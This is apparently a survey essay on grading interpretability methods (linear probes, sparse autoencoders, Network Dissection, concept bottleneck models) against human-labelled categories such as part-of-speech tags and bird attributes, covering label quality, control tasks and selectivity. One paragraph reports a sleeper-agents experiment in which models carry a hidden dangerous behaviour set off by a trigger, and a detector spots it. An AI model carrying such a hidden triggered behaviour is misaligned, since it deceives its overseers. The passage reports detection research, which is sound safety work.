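# Grading interpretability methods against human-defined categories

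## What does it mean to grade an interpretability method against human categories?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a neural network. Its methods produce claims such as "this layer represents parts of speech" or "this unit responds to legal terms". To judge a method, researchers usually compare its results with labelled concepts, which are categories that people have already defined and marked on data, such as grammatical tags on the words of a text, attributes marked on photographs, or statements sorted into true and false. The labelled concepts serve as the right answers, so a method's score depends on how well it recovers them.

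Grading a method against human categories would be uncontroversial if networks were known to sort the world as people do. Linguists have tagged large bodies of text with the category "noun", for example, and a language model that writes grammatical English plausibly needs something like it. But nobody put that category into the model, which was trained to predict text and learned the distinctions that helped with that.

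### The methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. If the model represents "noun", the activations for "dog", "treaty" and "sadness" should share something that the activation for "barked" lacks. Inspecting the entries one by one rarely reveals what they share, because a single entry often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

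A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled concept from a model's activations. To probe for "noun", they run tagged sentences through the model, save the activation for each word, train the classifier on some of the words and count how often it is right on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the set-up as two functions. The network *f* turns an input *x* into an activation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that activation to a guess about some property *z*. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

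A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reconstruct an activation **x** as

**x̂** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + c₃**f**₃ + …

where each **f** is a direction and each c a strength that is zero or positive. Training minimises the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a constant times the sum of the strengths. The added penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few directions take part in any one reconstruction. One unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and its strength, is a latent. The hope is that each latent stands for one thing, and that if the model has a category "noun", some latent will fire on nouns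 and on little else.

The word "latent" has a different meaning in "latent knowledge", which is information that a model has and uses but does not report in its outputs. Suppose a prompt gives a string of questions with wrong answers, then asks whether "walk" is a noun in "We went for a walk". The model might continue the pattern and answer "no", even though its internal processing treats the word as a noun. A method for eliciting latent knowledge tries to recover the "yes", often from the model's activations. Researchers commonly test such methods on statements that people have marked true or false.

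### Why a stand-in is needed

Grading an interpretability method directly would require a list of the concepts that the network really uses, and no such list exists. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give this lack of ground truth as a reason why evidence for the validity of SAE interpretations is thin. The problem is already present in the mathematics of the method. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of "unknown" vectors, the network's true features, and want a dictionary in which every true feature has a close match. Nobody can check the match directly because the true features are unknown.

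Accurate reconstruction is also not enough to choose a dictionary, so some outside criterion has to help. As Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Small changes to the size of the dictionary or the strength of the penalty can produce a very different set of latents with a similar error.

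Human-labelled concepts can serve as the answer key. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether parts of speech such as "noun" could be recovered from LLaMA-3-8B using a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents. They used the GUM treebank, a collection of English texts from many genres, in which each of the 252,284 tokens has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. For each tag, they trained a classifier to identify the words with that tag from the latents that were active. Scores were high for most tags, and among the open classes (those that readily admit new words), they were highest for nouns and verbs.

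The 17 tags are an ontology, a set of categories that a person, a labelling scheme or a model uses to describe the world. People have more than one ontology for grammar. The Penn Treebank, another standard corpus, uses 45 tags, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns, so "noun" is one category in the first scheme and several in the second. A network also has an ontology, in that it draws some distinctions and not others. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural description in human terms. When a network's categories don't match the human ones one to one, there is an ontology mismatch, and an answer key written in human categories has no entry for what the network does.

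### Training, scoring and naming

Labels do three jobs, and discussions of "human categories" in interpretability easily run them together.

Human labels can be used to train the method. Researchers train a probe for "noun" on text in which people have marked the nouns. Belinkov notes the drawback that researchers must choose the property in advance, and that in practice they choose from what existing datasets annotate, many of which are only in English. Training an SAE doesn't require these labels.

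Human labels can be used to score an interpretability method. A probe is also trained on the same kind of label, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. Training labels can differ from scoring labels, however. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger sets off. The experimenters built their detector from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or by no. They then scored it on whether the trigger was present, which was not in the pairs. The detector separated the two cases with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. This success is harder to attribute to the training labels than a probe's success on more words from the corpus it was trained on.

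Human categories can also be used to name what the method finds. A latent comes with only a number and a direction, so someone has to decide that it means "noun". *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, therefore distinguishes a feature from the concept that describes it, and calls a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Cunningham and colleagues automated the naming by having a language model read passages on which a latent fired, write a description, and use that description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. One latent was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is close to a schoolbook definition of a verb. It scored −0.11, so the description predicted its activity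 slightly worse than no description would have. Another latent, for words with the letter W, scored 0.55.

Researchers bring in human categories more openly when they name features by hand. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) discusses researchers who sorted features into groups, or "supernodes", before they could make sense of a map of a model's computation, and calls this work "ontological scaffolding". But according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), many latents have activation patterns that do not map cleanly onto human conceptual categories. An evaluation that counts only latents with good names leaves these out.

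### From a score to a conclusion

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the labelled data. A conclusion about the network alone therefore needs an argument that the other three do not explain the score.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, and it assigned the right part of speech to 97.2% of words. The probe may have read a category that the network had formed, or it may have learned the category from its labels. Activations carry a good deal of information about which word is present, so a probe can memorise a label for each word. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), the probe learns that "walk" goes with "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and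 Liang devised control tasks, which give each word a random label, to measure how much a probe can memorise. The probe may also read something else in the activations that correlates with the category. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

A probe that detects nouns, one that has memorised a list of words, and one that relies on word frequency can have similar accuracy on ordinary text. Unusual cases help distinguish them. A memorised list that labels "walk" as a verb fails on "We went for a walk", and the frequency cue fails on a noun whose frequency is typical of another class. Even if a probe handles both cases correctly, the network may not use the category, since later layers may ignore information encoded in an earlier one.

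A low score is also hard to interpret. The network may lack the concept, or the method may have failed, for instance because a linear probe cannot detect a category that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Belinkov quotes several early probing studies that took low accuracy to mean the network lacked the concept, and Barez and colleagues now list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probes.

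The network may also sort words into different categories than people do. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measured how well a word's part-of-speech tag predicts whether a latent fires. For many latents in early layers, the AUC was about 0.8, against 0.5 for chance. Nouns (grouped with proper nouns) and a broad class of "meaning words" were good predictors, while verbs were weaker. A latent that tracked meaning words in general would be a poor noun detector, because it would fire on many other words, even though the distinction it tracked was real. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found three latents that respond to apostrophes in different contexts, including one for forms like "I'll" and one for forms like "don't". A grader looking for a single apostrophe latent would mark each of them as incomplete. This split may also come from the autoencoder rather than the network,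 and the score can't show which.

The same network and labels can receive different grades depending on how strictly the grader defines a match. Bondielli and colleagues found no one-to-one match between latents and tags, so requiring a single "noun" latent would produce a failing grade. When they allowed groups, they found that small sets of latents supported each category. They measured this by counting how many of the most relevant latents were needed for 95% of the words with a given tag to activate at least one of them.

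Each of these causes calls for its own test, and the later sections take them one by one.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A more general objection to human answer keys comes from work on explaining a model's individual predictions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

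They also imagine a system that highlights words in the input to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, make better decisions and rate the system useful, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it works. Helping users therefore shows only that plausible explanations accompanied correct answers.

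Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation should work as well for a model's mistakes as for its successes, whereas gold labels carry assumptions about what the model *should* do. The argument extends readily to probes. Suppose the model represents "walk" in "We went for a walk" as a verb. Grading against the correct label, "noun", penalizes a probe that faithfully reports "verb" and rewards one that has learned enough grammar from its training labels to output "noun" despite the model's error. Barez and colleagues apply the same distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to probing, and call for causal tests before a plausible reading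 is treated as a faithful one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, found shortcomings in both definitions and argued that an account of a method must include how people understand its output. This matters for naming latents, because people who see a latent named "noun" will assume that much of what they know about nouns applies to it.

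The objection is strong against using labels as a full answer key, but weaker against a more modest use. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, though they don't take this as a reason to accept gold labels. Rocchi and colleagues, who work on vision models, propose human-labelled concepts as a "partial sanity check". They take the directions that a supervised model learns for a set of labelled concepts and test whether a non-negative weighted sum of a few SAE latents can reconstruct them. The SAE may find any number of other concepts without penalty, but if it recovers none of the expected ones, they see reason to question the whole decomposition. They say that the labelled concepts are not ground truth, and that they reflect human choices, biases and the limits of annotation.

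On this reply, then, grading against human categories tests whether a method finds what there was independent reason to expect, not whether it is faithful to the model. The value of the test depends on how good that reason is. For "noun" in a fluent model of English, the reason is fairly good, and a method's failure to find any trace of the category, in one latent or in many, would need explaining. A miss would count for much less if annotators had marked the category mainly because it was easy to mark.

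## Where do the categories come from, and how sound are they?

Most of the labels researchers use to grade interpretability methods were created before the methods, for other purposes. Linguists and engineers tagged words to train programs to parse sentences, and vision researchers outlined objects in photographs to train programs to recognise them. Their decisions about what to label, and in how much detail, now determine which answers about a network count as correct.

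### Labels for language

The Penn Treebank, the usual source of part-of-speech labels for English, dates from 1989–1992. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes how a team at the University of Pennsylvania tagged more than 4.5 million words of newswire, government abstracts, computer manuals and other text. The corpus was intended partly for building statistical models of grammar, and rare tags would leave such models with too few examples. The team therefore used far fewer tags than the earlier Brown Corpus, which had 87 simple tags. They dropped distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or from the structure of the sentence. As a result, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions share a tag, so a probe trained on these tags can't show whether a network separates "after lunch" from "after we ate".

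The team listed 48 tags, 36 for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs. The usual count is 45, as in the UMass (2017) lecture slides on tagging standards. The difference is in the punctuation tags.

Universal Dependencies (UD) has 17 coarser part-of-speech tags, which Bondielli and colleagues looked for in LLaMA-3-8B. It also links the words of a sentence into a tree of grammatical relations. Its makers wanted annotations to be comparable across languages. PropBank marks who did what to whom with numbered roles, where Arg0 is roughly the doer and Arg1 the thing affected. OntoNotes adds labels for named entities, such as people, organisations and places. PropBank and OntoNotes both reuse *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Treebank, so findings about three kinds of linguistic category can all be based on text from the same newspaper.

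Evaluations of sparse autoencoders often use labels from text classification, such as the topic of a news article, the sentiment of a product review, or the profession of the person in a short biography. Each label applies to a whole passage, and some come with the text, like a reviewer's star rating. Researchers originally collected the biographies to study gender bias in programs that predict people's occupations.

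### Labels for images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a set of labels called Broden to name single units of image-recognition networks. They merged five existing datasets covering scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, and added eleven colour names automatically. They unified synonyms, dropped position words such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. This left 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

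To name a unit, they run every image through the network and find the regions *M* where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. They compare these with the regions *L* that have a given label:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

This "intersection over union" is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the dataset. The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects how many detectors they count, not how networks rank.

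The vocabulary matters more. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether each unit's Broden name fitted the image patches that activated it most. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For descriptions that people had written of the same units, they accepted 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers detect, and a unit that responds to something outside the vocabulary scores badly even if its meaning is clear.

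Bau and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it classifies exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A low count can therefore mean that concepts don't line up with single units, even though the layer contains the information needed to tell them apart.

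### Errors and disagreement

The Pennsylvania team tested how well trained people agree on parts of speech. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged some texts from scratch and corrected an automatic tagger's output on others. On average, two annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when working from scratch and 4.1% when correcting. Correcting took less than half the time and produced fewer errors when compared with a carefully checked version, so the team made the whole corpus that way. But some of the added agreement presumably came from annotators going along with the tagger, as Manning (2011) points out in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, so the Treebank's human labels partly reflect the output of a 1980s program.

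Manning wanted to know why automatic taggers had stalled at just over 97% accuracy, which many researchers took to be the limit of human consistency. He went through 100 errors made by a good tagger and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the apparent error | Share |
|---|---|
| No standard in the manual, or annotators inconsistent | 28% |
| Needs wider knowledge of grammar or context | 19.5% |
| A tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16% |
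| Treebank tag plainly wrong | 15.5% |
| Right tag unclear even in context | 12% |
| Word unknown, or never seen with this tag | 9% |

More than half of the errors involved a wrong, inconsistent or unclear label. Annotators had tagged expressions like "the '30s" as numbers about half the time and as plural nouns the other half. An earlier researcher had found that the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag given to common words such as "about".

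Manning then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the Treebank. Correcting both the training and the test text raised accuracy on the development set from 97.28% to 97.75%. Correcting only the training text lowered it to 97.21%, because the test text still contained the old mistakes. A probe could likewise score lower because it had learned a more consistent category than the annotators applied. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2%, and at that level a difference of a few tenths of a point between two probes is weak evidence about the networks behind them.

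Some cases have no correct tag. "Worth" occurs 114 times in the *Wall Street Journal* text, tagged 65 times as an adjective, 39 times as a noun and 10 times as a preposition. Many of the noun tags are right, as in "net worth", but in "worth the search" the word behaves partly like an adjective and partly like a preposition. A note under "worth" in the source file of the Treebank's manual reads: "Sorry, there ain't no 'right' way for these." Manning advises picking a tag by convention and admitting that it is a convention. Annotators could give two tags when in doubt, but they did so for only 147 words, or 0.01% of the text, so the published labels show almost none of the doubt.

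### The choice of linguistic scheme

Even careful annotators will produce different labels if they work from different theories of grammar. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, asked whether this changes what a probe finds. They used 11,300 English sentences in which the same words are labeled with semantic roles from three schemes, including VerbNet, which uses a few dozen general roles such as Agent and Instrument, and FrameNet, which defines roles separately for each type of situation, such as buying. They repeated the experiment on 2,800 German sentences.

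| Scheme | "She" in "She bought a car" | Role labels (English / German) | Probe accuracy (English / German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | 5 / 10 | 96% / 71% |
| VerbNet | Agent | 23 / 29 | 94% / 73% |
| FrameNet | Buyer | 189 / 300 | 92% / 59% |

The English accuracies are close, but the probes did not always draw on the same layers of the network, a multilingual version of Google's language model BERT. The probe learned a weight for each layer, and the weights show which layers it draws on. For the word that fills the role ("she"), the probes for all three schemes drew on the layers that are also most useful for recovering syntax. For the verb, the PropBank probe drew on the same syntactic layers, whereas the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew on lower layers that identify the word. A researcher who had tried only PropBank would have concluded that BERT's information about the verb's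 role is mainly syntactic.

In German, PropBank behaved like the other two. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the labels were made. The German labels began as FrameNet annotations, which other researchers later converted to PropBank's numbers, and the numbering stayed consistent within each FrameNet situation. Datasets that share a scheme's name can therefore contain different categories.

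Syntax trees raise the same problem. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant that more often treats function words as heads. In "has chased the cat from the room", UD links "chased" to "room" and attaches "from" to "room". SUD links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room", and makes "has" the root instead of "chased". The researchers trained probes to rebuild both kinds of tree from BERT and ELMo in 13 languages, and measured the share of words attached to the correct parent.

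UD scored about 4 percentage points higher than SUD on average when the probe could combine all of BERT's layers. In the best-performing layers, the gap was more than 10 points for Italian and Japanese. SUD scored higher for Basque, and neither was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

UD's lead could mean either that BERT's activations are arranged more like UD trees or that this type of probe, which estimates each word's depth and its distance from other words, does badly on tall trees. The scores fit both explanations. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 links against 4.2 for UD, and UD's lead was larger in languages where SUD added more height (a correlation of 0.82). Ordinary parsers, which can adjust BERT's weights, learned the two schemes about equally well, at 89.9% and 89.6%, so SUD is not harder to learn in general.

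### The choice of images

Vision researchers may agree on a word like "dog" and still get different results, because they have to represent it with a particular set of pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene-classification network twice with the same methods, using a different dataset from Broden each time, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

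Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units it compared, depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit may respond to both concepts, but the name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

They also trained a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the learned directions. The classifiers worked well, with a mean AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the datasets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k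 images. This evidence suggests that a direction found for *dog* in a network is specific to dogs as they appear in the dataset used to find it.

Many of the labelled concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were meant to explain. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each category is, the median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "shower" (18.8%). If bathrooms are easier for a network to recognise than showers, the network probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first detecting its shower. People also struggled with the vocabulary. Paid volunteers who were asked to mark the concepts present in an image found 72% of them when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32.

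### The audit of the CUB birds

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 312 attributes such as the shape of the beak. Each photograph was labelled by one Mechanical Turk worker, who also rated how certain each judgement was. CUB has become the standard test for concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes from an image and then predict the species from the attributes. This design is meant to let a person check and correct the predicted attributes.

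Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' attribute labels, without the photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%, so these models must be using information about the species that the labels lack.

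That information may be legitimate. A model that processes the photograph can pick up gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out, and a single worker makes mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a reference band, not a ceiling. The comparison also mixes two sets of labels. Most researchers use a processed version of CUB with 112 attributes, in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same list. The two models in the audit reached 72.6% and 76.9% with these species-level labels. They reached 58.2% and 67.5% with the workers' labels for individual photographs, which the 37.5% classifier also used. This narrows the gap to 21 to 30 points, which is still large.

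The species-level labels match the workers' labels in only about 82% of cases, and in about 84% when the comparison keeps only the judgements that workers were most certain of. Sometimes they differ because a part such as the beak is hidden. More often, the worker saw an attribute that the majority vote had removed, for instance because only one sex has it. A program that reported exactly what the worker saw would therefore get about 82% for concept accuracy. Both models score about 95%, so they must be predicting attributes that are typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show them. In these labels, "curved beak" means "belongs to a species whose beak is usually curved", and a model can get a perfect score by recognising the species and looking up its list of attributes.

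Saralajew and colleagues saw the effect in a model that computes each attribute from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on species-level labels, its strongest evidence for head attributes lay on the head 80% of the time, but its strongest evidence for body attributes lay on the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head, which identifies the species well, to predict attributes of the rest of the bird. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

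### What an evaluator should state

Anyone who reports a score against labelled concepts should state who made the labels, why they made them, and what each label applies to, such as a word in its sentence, a photograph or a whole species. They should also state how many people judged each item, how often those people agreed, and whether a program proposed the labels first. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a score of 95% is good or, as with CUB, suspicious.

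Other facts about the labels take an experiment to establish. A classifier given only the labels as input measures how much they can explain. Repeating the analysis with a second annotation scheme or a second set of images tests whether the finding still holds. Where no second annotation exists, the claim should be limited to the labels and data tested. For example, a probe trained on PropBank supports a claim about PropBank roles in a named corpus, not about semantic roles in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data, though they concede that few such datasets exist.

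Measures that go beyond accuracy don't remove the need for this. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, propose several for concept bottleneck models, including one for leakage, meaning information about the class that a predicted concept carries beyond its proper meaning:

leakage = max(0, *I*(*c*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*\*, *y*)/*H*(*y*))

*c* is the predicted concept, *c*\* is the labelled concept and *y* is the class. *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the class. The label sets how much the predicted concept should reveal about the class. CUB's species-level labels depend only on the species, so they tend to reveal more about it than the workers' labels do. The same predictions can therefore show less leakage when the evaluator uses the species-level labels.

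## Did the probe find the category or learn it?

Even when the labels are sound, high accuracy doesn't show whether the network had already formed the category or the probe learned it from the labels.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Hewitt and Liang start from the premise that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of it. This includes labellings nobody would expect a network to use, such as whether a word's third letter is a vowel.

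Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the premise for most current language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it, almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. Each part of the network is a smooth function of its weights, so the weights that give two different prompts the same activations form a vanishingly thin set, like a curve drawn on a dartboard. Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in that set, and training doesn't push them into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed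 activation.

A probe can tag most words with the correct part of speech from word identity alone. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tested a dictionary that looks up each word's tag in the training data. It tagged 86% of words correctly in English and 72% in Marathi. A probe's 97% accuracy on English is therefore less impressive than it looks, although that figure comes from a different corpus and tag set.

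### The control task

Hewitt and Liang build their control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising, in four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Linguists call these word types, as opposed to the individual occurrences of a word.
2. For each word type, draw a tag at random from the tags of the real task. Hewitt and Liang drew from the 45 Penn Treebank tags in proportion to their frequency, so that each tag stayed about as common as before.
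3. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a word its type's random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on held-out text.

An example language has four words, "we", "walk", "dogs" and "daily", and four equally likely tags. The training text is "We walk" and "Dogs walk". The test text is "We walk dogs" and "Daily walk".

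| Word | Real tag in "We walk dogs" | Real tag in "Daily walk" | Control tag everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| we | pronoun | – | noun |
| walk | verb | noun | adjective |
| dogs | noun | – | noun |
| daily | – | adjective | verb |

The test text contains five words. Four of them ("we", "dogs" and "walk" twice) also occur in the training text, so a probe with a good memory can get their control tags right. "Daily" is new. Its tag came from an independent draw, so the probe can only guess, with a one in four chance of success. The highest score it can expect is 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/4 = 85%. In general,

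ceiling = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

where *s* is the share of test words whose types occurred in training and *g* is the chance of guessing right on the others.

Suppose the probe were replaced with a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. On the control task, the table would get four of the five words right, plus "daily" with a correct guess. On the real task, it would tag "walk" as a verb both times, which is wrong in "Daily walk", and it has no entry for "daily", so only three words are certain to be right. The table does better on the random labels than on the real ones because the random labels never depend on context.

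The recipe needs a change for syntax trees, where the real task is to give the position of each word's parent in the sentence. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

### Selectivity

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of intermediate units, which lets them learn nonlinear rules.

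| Part-of-speech probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The layer gave the probe far more capacity (the range of labellings it can fit) than the real task needed. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of probes with hidden layers.

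The trade-off is harder for syntax. The simplest probe for a word's parent, which is bilinear, scored 89.0% on real parents and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real parents but 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about trees, and they accept that a researcher may prefer the hidden-layer probe here, tuned to memorise less.

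Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a high score by memorising. To look for a difference in practice, Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of the two kinds of tagging probe. The one with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. They suspect that it combined two signals, a plural ending and a proper name, into a category that the network had not formed. The linear probe made this error less often, but it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns.

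### Which layer knows more about grammar?

ELMo has two layers above its word vectors, and earlier researchers had found that the first was better for tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on layer 1, with 97.2% compared with 96.6% on layer 2. But its selectivity was higher on layer 2, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on layer 1.

Their explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that as a shortcut. The control scores, 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2, fit this explanation. On this reading, a probe on layer 2 relies less on word identity and more on information the network computed from context.

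A linear probe scored 96.3% on the output of a network of the same general type that took the word vectors as input but had random, untrained weights, so by accuracy alone layer 2 seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. The untrained network's selectivity was 20.6, well below layer 2's 31.4 but still high for a network that had learned nothing about context. Researchers who report selectivity therefore need an untrained network for comparison, much as evaluators of sparse autoencoders need random baselines.

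Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, later tested the explanation more directly. Rather than subtracting a memorisation score, they gave the probe the word vector *B* for free and asked what the layer's activation φ(*X*) added:

Perf([*B*; φ(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

One probe receives the word vector alongside the activation, and the other receives the word vector alongside a row of zeros. Because both probes receive the word vector, a layer isn't penalized for discarding information that the word vector already contains.

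For fine-grained English tags, a simple comparison with the word vectors gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. The new method gave 0.21 and 0.20. Word identity accounted for most of layer 1's lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but layer 1 stayed ahead. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors lasted into much deeper layers than the simple comparison suggested.

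### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether the probe found the category or learned it as a "false dichotomy". They start from what probing is supposed to measure. If the aim is to find out how much an activation *R* reveals about a tag *T*, the natural quantity is mutual information:

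*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected loss can't fall below *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is.

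By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can add information about something else. A network computes its activations from the sentence *S*, so the activations hold at most as much information about the tags as the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, one can also compute the sentence from the activations, so both hold the same amount. Under that condition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, and so do those of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would measure a property of English and reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on this definition, looking for syntax in a network's activations is "nonsensical". They had to assume that BERT keeps sentences distinct, a property Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only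 models.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. They consider this trivial and unlike language, since the best solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memory when learning words is a large part of learning a language. They also interpret the comparison of errors differently, arguing that the probe with a hidden layer misrepresents the activations less often because it was more accurate overall.

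Their alternative keeps the real labels and changes the activations. A control function *c* replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and the gain is what context adds:

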